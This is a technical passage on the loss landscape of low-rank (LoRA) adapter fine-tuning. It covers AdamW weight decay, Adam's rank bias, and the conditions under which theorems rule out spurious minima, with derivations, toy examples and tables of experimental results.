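All of this assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but adapters usually train with Adam or AdamW. If we add the squared penalty to the loss and run Adam, Adam divides the penalty's gradient, like the rest of the gradient, by its running estimate of each weight's gradient size. AdamW leaves the penalty out of the loss and multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ directly. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) introduced AdamW and proved that the two procedures differ for adaptive optimisers. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) repeats that they coincide only for unmodified stochastic gradient descent.

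Suppose instead that AdamW runs on the full dataset and converges. The decay on each weight must then cancel Adam's step. Adam divides the gradient by its own size, so the step is $+1$ or $-1$ times the learning rate unless the gradient is zero. Every weight therefore either has zero gradient or has reached size $1/\lambda$. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) proved the general result that if full-batch AdamW converges, it reaches a stationary point of the original loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$ in size.

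At $\lambda = 0.01$ that cap is 100, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 10. A typical entry of $A$ starts between 0.02 and 0.08, so an adapter is unlikely to get near the cap, and below it the constraint has no effect on the rank of $X$. Kobayashi and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion by keeping the constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Under simplifying assumptions, AdamW's stationary points are those of a squared penalty whose strength is $\lambda$ times this constant. For $\lambda = 0.01$ that strength is $10^{-10}$, far below the 0.005 or so needed to bring the rank down to 5 on SST-2.

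With small batches, the gradients never settle to zero, so the penalty is larger. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* shows that if Adam's gradient scales were fixed, decoupled decay would equal a squared penalty whose strength for each weight is $\lambda$ times that weight's gradient scale. If gradients fluctuate by about 0.001, a decay of 0.01 acts like a penalty of about 0.00001. Because this penalty is uneven across weights, the proof that it equals the nuclear norm no longer applies.

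Even so, AdamW's decay can lower rank when training runs long enough. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters from scratch and varied the decay on the attention matrices, which a transformer multiplies in pairs, as an adapter does with its two factors. Stronger decay gave products of clearly lower rank, and in a smaller memory task the imbalance between the two factors vanished faster with more decay. An attention decay of about 0.1 gave the best language-model predictions, though they were only slightly better than with no decay. The paired attention matrices were also close to balanced in the released 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

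### How much decay adapters really get

Published adapter work uses similar nominal values. Kim and colleagues trained their rank-8 adapters on SST-2 with $\lambda = 0.01$, and Kobayashi and colleagues report 0.1 for the original LoRA fine-tuning runs. But the effect of decay also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their language models for about 100,000 steps at learning rates up to 0.001. With a decay of 0.1, that is enough to shrink a starting weight to less than 1% of its size if gradient updates don't offset the decay. An adapter trained for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 loses about 1% of each starting weight with a decay of 0.01, and about 10% with a decay of 0.1.

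Decay therefore barely changes the random initial values of $A$, and the factors never get close to the balance that the nuclear-norm result requires. In each step, Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, and decay moves it by the learning rate times $\lambda$ times the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the decay is about one five-hundredth of the Adam step. The ranks in the table above come from an explicit nuclear-norm penalty under a different optimiser, so one can't infer from them what rank an adapter reaches with AdamW at the same nominal $\lambda$.

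### Adam's own bias in factorised problems

If the explicit penalty is this weak, the optimiser's bias matters more, and Adam's is toward higher rank. Singh found that Adam recovers low-rank matrices less accurately than gradient descent and ends at solutions with a higher effective rank (a smooth count of the singular values that matter). When the true matrix had rank three, the effective rank was 14.5 for Adam and 5.4 for a version of Adam that shares one step-size scale across all weights.

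Gradient descent learns the strongest directions first. Adam makes this order less distinct because it scales each parameter's step separately, which gives weak directions large steps. An intermediate version that shares scales only within each row, which restores the rotation symmetry, produced an effective rank of 9.0.

The same ordering appeared in small transformers that Singh trained from scratch. The change in the query–key product had an effective rank of 12.3 under stochastic gradient descent, 14.2 with the shared scale and 17.1 under Adam. None of these runs used weight decay. Singh notes that decay penalizes all rotated copies of the factors equally, so adding it would push the product toward low rank without restoring the symmetry that Adam breaks.

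*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) also finds that Adam has its own bias among solutions that fit the data. It compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent on products of several matrices with noisy labels. Near the minima, stochastic gradient descent drifts toward solutions where the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries is small, while Adam reduces the sum of their square roots. Adam's solutions generalised worse in this problem, but its bias helped on networks with diagonal factors, where the true solution was sparse. The bias follows individual weights rather than singular directions, which determine an adapter's rank.

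## When does the adapter loss have no bad minima at all?

Neither the standard initialization nor weight decay pushes practical adapters very hard toward low rank. Training could still succeed if the loss has no spurious minima. Researchers have proved that it has none under two sets of conditions. One requires few training examples, and the other requires the loss to curve by similar amounts in all low-rank directions. Both usually also require a wider adapter than people train.

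### Few examples in the kernel regime

Jang and colleagues assume that the model's outputs are linear in the update $X$. They keep the product $X = AB^{\mathsf T}$ and train both factors, so the problem stays non-convex. With $N$ training examples and $K$ outputs per example, output $j$ on example $i$ equals its pretrained value plus $\langle G_{ij}, X\rangle$, where $G_{ij}$ is the gradient of that output with respect to the frozen weights and the brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. The loss therefore depends on $X$ only through these $KN$ numbers. It is convex in them for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. The results also cover adapters on several layers, because their factors can be stacked into one tall $A$ and one tall $B$.

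Their first theorem shows that some best update has a rank $r$ with

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \leq KN.$$

To see why, we stack the two factors into one matrix $Q$ with $m+n$ rows and let $Z = QQ^{\mathsf T}$, which contains $X$ as its upper right block. If the best $Z$ has rank $r$, the symmetric matrices that act only within the same $r$ directions form a family with $r(r+1)/2$ dimensions. When that is more than $KN$, some non-zero member of the family leaves all $KN$ numbers unchanged, so adding or subtracting a small multiple of it doesn't change the data loss. The weight-decay penalty can't change either, since otherwise one of the two moves would improve on the best $Z$. We can therefore keep moving until an eigenvalue of $Z$ reaches zero and the rank drops by at least one, and repeat until $r(r+1)/2 \le KN$.

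The bound can be exact. For three examples and one output, Jang and colleagues use the loss

$$\tfrac13(x_{11}-1)^2 + \tfrac13(x_{22}-4)^2 + (x_{12}+x_{21})^2.$$

Every zero-loss matrix has 1 and 4 on the diagonal and $x_{21} = -x_{12}$, so its determinant is $4 + x_{12}^2$ and its rank is 2. The theorem allows rank 2 here, because $2\cdot 3/2 = 3$.

### Why a wide adapter has no traps in this regime

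The second theorem covers adapters with $r(r+1)/2 > KN$. It adds a small term $\langle P, QQ^{\mathsf T}\rangle$ to the loss, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. This term acts like additional weight decay, slightly uneven across the rows of the factors. For almost every $P$, however small, every second-order stationary point of the perturbed loss is a global minimum.

The proof has two steps. The first, which Jang and colleagues take from older work on matrix factorisation, concerns an adapter whose stacked factor $Q$ has linearly dependent columns. Then $Qw = 0$ for some unit vector $w$, so that after a rotation of the columns one of them is idle. Write the whole loss as a convex function $\phi(Z)$ and let $S$ be its gradient at $Z = QQ^{\mathsf T}$. Moving from $Q$ to $Q + t\,zw^{\mathsf T}$, for any vector $z$, gives

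$$(Q + t\,zw^{\mathsf T})(Q + t\,zw^{\mathsf T})^{\mathsf T} = Z + t^2zz^{\mathsf T},$$

which changes the loss by about $t^2 z^{\mathsf T}Sz$. At a second-order stationary point this can't be negative for any $z$, so $S$ has no negative eigenvalues. The gradient condition also gives $SQ = 0$, and hence $\langle S, Z\rangle = 0$. Convexity then implies, for every other symmetric $Z'$ without negative eigenvalues,

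$$\phi(Z') \geq \phi(Z) + \langle S, Z'\rangle - \langle S, Z\rangle \geq \phi(Z).$$

So $Z$ is a global minimum. Moving the idle column in any direction does not raise the loss to first order, and if no such move lowers the loss, no other change can.

The second step shows that the columns of $Q$ are dependent. At a stationary point, $(C + \lambda I + P)\,Q = 0$, where $C$ is a symmetric matrix built from a weighted sum of the $KN$ gradients $G_{ij}$. If all $r$ columns of $Q$ were independent, $C + \lambda I + P$ would have at least $r$ zero eigenvalues. Symmetric matrices with at least $r$ zero eigenvalues form a set with $r(r+1)/2$ fewer dimensions than the space of all symmetric matrices. Varying $C$ adds at most $KN$ dimensions. When $r(r+1)/2$ is larger than $KN$, the matrices $P$ that allow independent columns therefore form a set of zero volume, and a random $P$ has zero probability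 of being in it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two-by-two loss from the first section depends on four numbers, so the theorem requires three columns, but two are enough to remove the spurious minimum.

### How many columns that takes

Jang and colleagues tested the theory with 32 examples and two labels, so $KN = 64$. The count $r(r+1)/2$ is 55 at adapter rank $r = 10$ and 66 at $r = 11$, so the theory applies only at rank 11 or higher. The required rank grows like $\sqrt{2KN}$.

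| Training examples $N$ | Outputs $K$ | Smallest rank the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,414 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 31,623 |

The last row is roughly the situation of a language model, where each predicted token counts as an example and the outputs are the scores of all the words and word pieces in the vocabulary. The required rank then exceeds the dimensions of the weight matrices. Cross-entropy doesn't change when the same constant is added to all the outputs, so only $K-1$ numbers per example matter. This lowers the required rank for the 32 examples from 11 to 8 but makes almost no difference for a language model.

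Jang and colleagues linearised RoBERTa-base and fine-tuned it on six language tasks with full-batch gradient descent, adapting only the query and value matrices of the last layer. They compared adapters with full fine-tuning under a nuclear-norm penalty. They also linearised an image model (48 photographs of bean leaves, three labels) and a speech model (64 recordings, four labels). In every case the training curves reached the same final loss, but low-rank adapters took longer. Jang and colleagues suspect that low rank creates plateaus or saddles that slow training.

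These results agree with the theorem but don't test its threshold, because no adapter below the threshold got stuck.

### Two gaps in the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary LoRA training, which adds no perturbation ($P = 0$). Jang and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing that bad minima are absent "generically". They also prove that if $P$ has Frobenius norm below $\epsilon$, any second-order stationary point of the perturbed loss comes within $2\epsilon\|X_\star\|_*$ of the lowest unperturbed loss, where $X_\star$ is the best update. If $X_\star$ has nuclear norm 6 and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the gap is at most 0.012.

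The missing case, $P = 0$, seems less worrying because any spurious minimum there must be flat in some direction that is not due to rotation. Suppose instead that the loss, with weight decay, were higher everywhere around a spurious minimum except at its rotated copies. A tiny perturbation would shift that minimum slightly without removing it, and its loss would stay well above the best value, which the theorem rules out.

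The convexity requirement is the more serious limitation. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) extends the dimension count to real, nonlinear networks, so that after almost every small perturbation all stationary points have dependent columns. The idle-column argument doesn't extend to these networks, because it uses the convexity of $\phi$. For any rank $r \geq 2$ and any amount of weight decay, the paper constructs a smooth non-convex loss with a strict spurious minimum where both factors are zero, and no small perturbation removes it.

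This can happen even when the update is a single number $x$. If the loss is flat around $x = 0$ and has a deep well further away, weight decay holds both factors at zero, and extra columns don't help because they too are subject only to the decay.

So the theorem describes real fine-tuning only as well as the linear approximation does. Jang and colleagues rely on earlier experiments in which the approximation held for many language tasks, though not all, when the fine-tuning examples were phrased as prompts. They also show that, within the linearised model and with a suitable weight decay, the solution's test loss exceeds the best achievable by at most an amount proportional to the nuclear norm of the ideal update and to $1/\sqrt N$.

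### Restricted isometry and the threshold of one third

The second group of results puts no limit on the number of examples. It comes from matrix sensing, where the loss is $\frac12\|\mathcal A(X - M)\|^2$ for a low-rank target $M$ and a list of linear measurements $\mathcal A$. The measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property of rank $k$ with constant $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|H\|_F^2 \leq \|\mathcal A(H)\|^2 \leq (1+\delta)\|H\|_F^2$$

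for every matrix $H$ of rank at most $k$. The middle term is the curvature of the loss in the direction $H$. With $\delta = 0$ the loss is a perfectly round bowl along low-rank directions, and a larger $\delta$ means a more stretched one. If the smallest and largest curvatures are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, rescaling the loss gives

$$\delta = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{\beta+\alpha}.$$

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, describe $\delta < 1/3$, or equivalently $\beta < 2\alpha$, as the classical range in which theorems rule out spurious minima. The adapter's rank must also be at least the target's rank. The trap in the first section had a curvature ratio of exactly 2, but it used a rank-one adapter for a rank-two target.

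Spurious minima do appear when the bowl is stretched far enough, even if the adapter is wide enough for the target. Take $M = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, a rank-one adapter and the loss

$$f(X) = \tfrac12\left(e_{11}^2 + 2\rho\,e_{11}e_{22} + e_{22}^2\right) + \tfrac{1+\rho}{2}\left(e_{12}^2 + e_{21}^2\right), \qquad E = X - M,$$

with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Its curvature lies between $1-\rho$ and $1+\rho$ in every direction, so $\delta = \rho$. The point $X = \mathrm{diag}(0, \rho)$ is stationary and has loss $\frac12(1-\rho^2)$, while the best loss is zero. To raise $x_{11}$ by a small $t$ from there, a rank-one matrix needs off-diagonal entries whose product is $\rho t$. The gain is about $(1-\rho^2)\,t$ and the cost at least about $(1+\rho)\rho\,t$. The cost exceeds the gain exactly when $\rho > 1/2$.

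For example, with $\rho = 0.6$, the curvature ratio is 4 and $\mathrm{diag}(0, 0.6)$ is a spurious minimum with loss 0.32. This family has no spurious minimum for $\delta$ between $1/3$ and $1/2$, where the classical guarantee no longer applies. A second column removes the spurious minimum at any $\rho$, because an unused column can raise $x_{11}$ without changing the off-diagonal entries.

### A rank condition for cross-entropy

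Zhang and colleagues turn that observation into a theorem about adapters trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. They don't linearise the model. Instead, they assume that the best update under a nuclear-norm penalty has rank $r_\star \leq r$. They also assume that along the straight line from that update to the stationary point in question, the loss has curvature between $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$ in every direction of rank up to $k$, where $k$ is at least $r + r_\star$. With $\delta$ defined as above, the stationary point is a global minimum if it is second-order and

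$$\frac{r}{r_\star} > \left(\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^2.$$

The expression is simpler in terms of the curvatures. Since $1 - \delta = 2\alpha/(\beta+\alpha)$, the fraction $2\delta/(1-\delta)$ equals $(\beta-\alpha)/\alpha$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{r}{r_\star} > \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}-1\right)^2.$$

| Curvature ratio $\beta/\alpha$ | $\delta$ | $r/r_\star$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
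| 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 49 |
| 33 | 0.94 | 1,024 |

The proof extends the idle-column argument. A trained adapter may have no column that is exactly idle, but it always has a weakest direction. Turning that direction toward something the adapter has missed has a side effect that raises the loss, and this effect grows with the direction's squared length and with $\beta$. If even the weakest direction is long, the surplus columns must be adding sizeable parts that the best update doesn't contain, and shrinking those parts lowers the loss. With enough surplus columns, at least one of these two moves always lowers the loss unless the adapter is already at the best update.

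Like the dimension count, the condition can be far stricter than necessary. In the example with $\rho = 0.6$, it requires ten columns, but two are enough.

Kim and colleagues measured a curvature ratio of about 8, which would require an adapter rank above $49\,r_\star$. Their best update on SST-2 has rank 3, so the adapter would need more than 147 columns. They used 8 columns. This comparison is only an illustration, because the two papers define the constants differently. Kim and colleagues measure the smallest curvature only toward the best update and the largest only along changes that one column of a factor can make. Zhang and colleagues' definition covers more directions, so for the same loss and region its ratio is at least as large.

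### What the rank sweeps show

Zhang and colleagues trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on one query matrix near the top of each of two models. They used MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, for the language model MPNet-base, and CIFAR-100 for a vision transformer. They first trained a classification head, then froze it.

| Adapter rank | MNLI validation loss | MNLI validation accuracy | CIFAR-100 training loss | CIFAR-100 validation loss |
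|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.874 | 60.5% | 0.114 | 1.239 |
| 16 | 0.832 | 63.6% | 0.106 | 1.229 |
| 64 | 0.802 | 65.5% | 0.094 | 1.225 |
| 256 | 0.775 | 67.0% | 0.071 | 1.224 |
| 512 | 0.768 | 67.3% | 0.058 | 1.222 |

These trends are consistent with their theory, as they say, but a lower loss at higher rank doesn't show that the extra columns removed bad minima. Loss also falls with rank in the low-rank approximation problem that Rushka and Klabjan solved, which has no bad minima. The remaining loss there depends only on the singular values that the adapter's rank is too low to fit. For a target with singular values 4 and 2, a rank-one adapter ends at a loss of 2 and a rank-two adapter at zero.

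The adapter's rank may well be too low here. Zhang and colleagues also optimised the whole matrix under a nuclear-norm penalty and got updates of rank 35 to 44 on MNLI and above 400 on CIFAR-100, counting singular values larger than a ten-thousandth of the largest. Most of those directions were weak, and 5 to 8 of them accounted for 99% of the update's squared Frobenius norm on MNLI. Even so, a rank-4 adapter could not match the full update. Slow training is another possible cause, since every run reached its lowest training loss in its last epoch.

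Repeated runs give weak evidence against bad minima. Three MNLI runs at rank 4 ended with objectives that differed by less than 0.002, while the gap between rank 4 and rank 256 was 0.062. If runs were ending in different bad minima, their objectives would probably vary more within a rank. But all the runs started from a zero update, so they could all have ended in the same nearby bad minimum.

### Whether the assumption holds in those models

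Zhang and colleagues did not compute $\delta$ or $r_\star$. Computing the restricted isometry constant exactly is intractable in general, even for a fixed set of linear measurements, and finding $r_\star$ would require a certified global minimum. Instead, they measured curvature in 24 directions derived from the MNLI data. Without the part of the curvature that comes from the model's nonlinearity, the ratio of largest to smallest curvature was 33 at the zero update and between 43 and 57 later in training. Even a ratio of 33 would require an adapter rank above 1,000, and the matrix has only 768 columns. Including more directions could only raise the ratio.

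With the nonlinear part included, 8 of the 24 curvatures at the zero update were negative. The theorem requires all of them to be positive, so it cannot rule out bad minima across that model's whole loss landscape for adapters of rank 16 or more. It could still apply to particular stationary points. By the end of training, runs with rank 64 or more had no negative curvature in the 24 directions, while rank-4 runs still had one or two slightly negative values.

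The full-matrix runs suggest the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues started them from two trained adapters, and on MNLI the runs stopped at objectives of 0.791 and 0.809. A loss that curves upward along all low-rank directions would have a single lowest point, so either the runs stopped too early or the curvature assumption fails between the two stopping points.

The curvature also depends on the fine-tuning data. A rank-one direction $uv^{\mathsf T}$ has almost no curvature of this kind unless the examples produce layer inputs that overlap with $v$ and a change along $u$ affects the model's outputs. Confident predictions also flatten the loss. When the model gives its top answer a probability of 99%, the example's weight in the curvature is at most about 0.02.

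Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting advice by choosing 17,526 MNLI examples in different ways, with the same number per label. Spreading the selection evenly over groups of examples with similar gradients gave test accuracies 1.1 to 1.4 points higher than concentrating it heavily in a few groups. On QNLI, a question-answering task, the gain was 5.5 to 6.8 points. The curvature ratio explains little of this. At the zero update it was 34 for the even selection and 39 for the concentrated one, but by the end of training it was 60 and 47, the reverse of what the theory would favour. The even selection did end with negative curvature in none of the 24 directions, compared with about four for the concentrated one. A simpler explanation is that the model learns more from varied examples.

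### Why more columns do not always help

For fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a wider adapter makes the rank condition easier to satisfy, but widening can also worsen these constants. They cover all directions of rank up to $r + r_\star$, so increasing $r$ cannot raise $\alpha$ or lower $\beta$. For a rank-one target, going from 8 columns to 64 raises the largest ratio $\beta/\alpha$ the theorem allows from 3.8 to 9. The extra width helps only if the actual ratio doesn't rise by more than that. Kim and colleagues define their constants over updates of rank at most $r$, and these also improve as $r$ shrinks. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming one pair of constants that holds for all the ranks they compare.

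The amount of data limits $\alpha$. In the linearised model, matrices with 768 columns that are zero outside their first $k$ rows have rank at most $k$ and form a family with $768k$ dimensions. If $768k$ is larger than $KN$, some non-zero member of the family changes none of the model's outputs, so the loss has no curvature along it and $\alpha = 0$. A rank-8 adapter with a rank-one target has $k = 9$, so the condition can't hold unless $KN$ is at least 6,912. Jang and colleagues' theorem covers the same adapter only when $KN$ is below 36, so neither theorem applies when $KN$ is from 36 to 6,911.

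For this reason, Kim and colleagues' remark that their theorem contains the earlier one is hard to accept. They argue that the perturbation makes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to $\epsilon$. But the perturbation is linear in $QQ^{\mathsf T}$, so it adds no curvature in $X$, and with 32 examples the loss itself has no curvature in most directions.

With plenty of data, $\alpha$ may well be positive. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, also linearise the network and study which low-rank weight changes affect its outputs on the data. This depends on a matrix that combines the layer's inputs with the sensitivity of the outputs to that layer. In their experiments on small networks and transformers, this matrix varied strongly from layer to layer. Its null space could include some directions in the full weight space but none of the low-rank directions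 that matter for the adapter. That supports the assumption $\alpha > 0$ but doesn't show how large $\alpha$ is, and the rank condition depends on its size relative to $\beta$.

People train adapters of far lower rank than either theorem requires. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) trained reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Rank-one adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved more of their reasoning ability. Even if the best update had rank one, the rank condition would cover these adapters only if the curvature ratio were below 2.

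## Why are bad minima said to be high-rank and large?

The theorems that rule out bad minima need wider adapters than people usually train. Kim and colleagues instead allow for bad minima and conclude that one would have to use every column of the adapter and lie far from the best update. Training that starts at zero would then be unlikely to reach it, and anyone who inspected the trained adapter would notice if it did.

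The analysis uses tools from matrix sensing, where a result about minima near the solution has limited value because nobody has a good guess at the solution in advance. In fine-tuning, the pretrained model is a good guess, so a theorem about the region around the best update can also cover the point where training starts.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares adapter training with full fine-tuning on the penalised loss $f(X) + \lambda\|X\|_*$. It makes three assumptions.

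1. The penalised loss has a global minimum $X_\star$ of rank $r_\star$, and the adapter has at least that many columns.
2. For every $X$ of rank at most $r$ within distance $D$ of $X_\star$, and for some $\alpha > 0$,
$$\langle \nabla f(X) - \nabla f(X_\star),\, X - X_\star\rangle \geq \alpha\,\|X - X_\star\|_F^2.$$
3. At every such $X$, the curvature of $f$ in directions of the form $UX + XV$ is at most a finite number $\beta$, where $U$ and $V$ are rank-one matrices of size one.

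In their conference talk, Kim and colleagues say the low-rank assumption is strong but approximately holds in most practical set-ups. They also say they don't know why so many fine-tuning tasks admit low-rank updates.

The condition on $\alpha$ means that, after subtracting the slope at $X_\star$, the loss must slope down toward $X_\star$, and more steeply with distance. It restricts the slope only in the direction of that one point, so $f$ can still be non-convex. The condition on $\beta$ applies only to changes that redirect part of the existing update. Both conditions are much weaker than requiring a neural network's loss to be convex.

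The condition on $\alpha$ still excludes some losses, such as the one from the previous section that is flat around zero and has a deep well further away. The slope of that loss is zero at zero, while at $X_\star$ the data loss still slopes downhill with strength $\lambda$ to balance the decay. The slope therefore decreases from zero to $X_\star$, whereas a positive $\alpha$ requires it to increase, so no positive $\alpha$ exists for a region that includes zero.

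### What a bad minimum has to look like

Let $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_r$ be the singular values of the update $X$ at a second-order stationary point within distance $D$ of $X_\star$. They belong to the point where training stopped, not to the best update. The theorem gives two possibilities. Either $X = X_\star$, or

$$\sigma_r > \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\sigma_{r_\star} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|X - X_\star\|_F^2 \;\geq\; \frac{\sigma_{r_\star+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}{1 - \dfrac{2\alpha\,\sigma_{r_\star}}{\beta\,\sigma_r}}.$$

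Since $\sigma_r$ can't be larger than $\sigma_{r_\star}$, the first inequality is impossible when $2\alpha > \beta$, so every second-order stationary point in the region is the global minimum. Kim and colleagues call this the special regime, and it is the classical range $\delta < 1/3$ from matrix sensing. When $2\alpha < \beta$, which they call the generic regime, bad minima can exist, but the weakest of their $r$ directions must be at least a sizeable fraction as strong as the $r_\star$-th strongest.

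For example, suppose that $\beta/\alpha = 8.02$, the adapter has 8 columns, and the best update has rank 3. Suppose also that training stops at an update whose three largest singular values are 1 and whose other five are equal to each other.

| Size of the other five | What the theorem implies |
|---|---|
| 0 | $X$ is the best update |
| 0.2 | impossible |
| 0.25 | at least 10.0 from the best update |
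| 0.3 | at least 1.6 from the best update |
| 1 | at least 2.6 from the best update |

An update therefore cannot have small but non-zero extra directions, which leaves a gap between good and bad endpoints. The distance bound is strongest just above the threshold. If the region has radius $D = 5$, the bound also rules out the row with 0.25.

The gap exists only if the adapter has spare columns ($r > r_\star$). When $r = r_\star$, the two singular values in the first inequality are the same and the sum in the second is empty, so in the generic regime neither inequality restricts anything.

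Kim and colleagues summarise this as training that succeeds or "fails loudly", a programming term for code that stops with an obvious error instead of continuing with a wrong result. Here the warning signs would be high rank, large size and poor accuracy on new data. Checking the rank takes little computation, because the singular values of $X$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the $r$-by-$r$ matrix $A^{\mathsf T}A\,B^{\mathsf T}B$. But they observed the poor accuracy in their experiment, and the theorem doesn't imply it. The check also works only if training has converged and weight decay has removed the unneeded directions from good solutions.

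### The proof in four steps

The proof starts from the gradient. Let $L$ and $R$ hold the left and right singular vectors of $X$. At a stationary point of the adapter loss,

$$\nabla f(X) = -\lambda LR^{\mathsf T} + S, \qquad L^{\mathsf T}S = 0, \quad SR = 0.$$

In the directions that $X$ uses, the data loss pulls each singular value upward with strength exactly $\lambda$, which cancels the decay. The matrix $S$ is the data loss's pull in the directions that $X$ doesn't use. If no singular value of $S$ exceeded $\lambda$, decay would be strong enough to keep those directions at zero, and $X$ would be the best update.

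Next comes the absence of negative curvature. Tilt the weakest direction of $X$ by a small amount $t$ toward the direction where $S$ is strongest. The loss then changes by at most

$$t^2\,\sigma_r\left(\lambda + \beta\sigma_r - \|S\|_2\right),$$

where $\|S\|_2$ is the largest singular value of $S$. At a second-order stationary point this can't be negative, so $\|S\|_2 \leq \lambda + \beta\sigma_r$. If $\sigma_r = 0$, the adapter has an idle column, and the argument for idle columns gives $\|S\|_2 \leq \lambda$. Let $Z$ be the part of $S$ above $\lambda$, which means that we lower each of its singular values by $\lambda$ and set any that would become negative to zero. The largest singular value of $Z$ is then at most $\beta\sigma_r$. An adapter whose weakest direction is short can't be missing much.

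The third step uses the rank of the best update. Consider $X - \kappa Z$ with $\kappa = \sigma_{r_\star}/(\beta\sigma_r)$. The added part has no singular value above $\sigma_{r_\star}$ and lies in directions that $X$ doesn't use, so the $r_\star$ strongest directions of $X$ remain the strongest. The closest matrix of rank $r_\star$ to $X - \kappa Z$ is therefore $X$ with its other $r - r_\star$ directions removed. Since $X_\star$ also has rank $r_\star$, it can't be closer. Writing this out and cancelling the terms that are perpendicular gives

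$$\sigma_{r_\star+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2 \;\leq\; \|X - X_\star\|_F^2 - 2\kappa\,\langle X - X_\star, Z\rangle.$$

Finally, the condition on $\alpha$, together with the fact that $X_\star$ minimises the penalised loss, gives $\langle X - X_\star, Z\rangle \geq \alpha\|X - X_\star\|_F^2$. Substituting this leaves

$$\sigma_{r_\star+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2 \;\leq\; (1 - 2\kappa\alpha)\,\|X - X_\star\|_F^2.$$

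If $2\kappa\alpha > 1$, the right side is negative unless $X = X_\star$. Otherwise, dividing by $1 - 2\kappa\alpha$ gives the distance bound. The paper's appendix omits $\beta$ from $\kappa$ at this step, but the outline in the main text includes it.

### How large a bad minimum has to be

The theorem bounds the distance from the best update, while the argument about starting at zero needs a bound on the distance from zero. Kim and colleagues get one from the triangle inequality:

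$$\|X\|_F \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{r_\star+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}{1 - 2\alpha\sigma_{r_\star}/(\beta\sigma_r)}} \;-\; \|X_\star\|_F.$$

They conclude that bad minima exist only outside a neighbourhood of zero. The formula doesn't give the radius of that neighbourhood, because it measures the bad minimum by its own singular values. But the proof contains a bound that does. Since $Z$ is perpendicular to $X$, the inequality in the last step becomes $-\langle X_\star, Z\rangle \geq \alpha\|X - X_\star\|_F^2$. The left side is at most $\beta\sigma_r\|X_\star\|_*$, so

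$$\sigma_r \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\|X - X_\star\|_F^2}{\|X_\star\|_*}.$$

With $\beta/\alpha = 8.02$, 8 columns and a best update of rank 3, every bad minimum in the region must have at least 15% of the best update's Frobenius norm. This rules out bad minima near zero, but a bad minimum could still be smaller than the best update.

The following nine-by-nine example has exactly that property. Let the target $M$ have a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, give the adapter 8 columns, and set weight decay to zero. With $E = X - M$ and $\rho = 0.778$, take

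$$f(X) = \tfrac12\|E\|_F^2 + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt8}\,e_{11}\left(e_{22} + \dots + e_{99}\right) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{i=2}^{9}\left(e_{1i}^2 + e_{i1}^2\right).$$

The curvature lies between $1-\rho$ and $1+\rho$, a ratio of about 8.0. The best update is $M$, with loss zero. A spurious minimum with loss 0.197 has 0.275 in each of the other eight diagonal entries and zero in the corner. Raising the corner by a small $t$ lowers the loss by about $0.39t$, but a rank-8 matrix can do this only by making off-diagonal entries nonzero, which raises the loss by at least about $0.49t$.

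This bad minimum is high-rank, with eight equal nonzero singular values, while the best update has only one. It is also far from the best update, at a distance of 1.27. Its nuclear norm is larger than the best update's (2.2 against 1), but its Frobenius norm is smaller (0.78 against 1), so it can safely be called large only in nuclear norm.

The example also shows that a curvature ratio of 8 doesn't rule out bad minima. *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime* (Zhang, 2021) gives the exact threshold for linear measurements and a rank-one target. Bad minima can't occur when the curvature ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is below $1 + 2\sqrt r$, and counterexamples exist at or above that value. For $r = 8$ columns, the threshold is about 6.7.

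### Many matrices and nearly low-rank targets

Kim and colleagues extend the theorem to the usual case of adapting many weight matrices at once, where each matrix has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $2\alpha > \beta$ for all of them, every second-order stationary point in the region is a global minimum. Otherwise, at any bad point, at least one matrix must satisfy the two inequalities above, but the others need not, so one would have to inspect every adapted matrix to find a failure.

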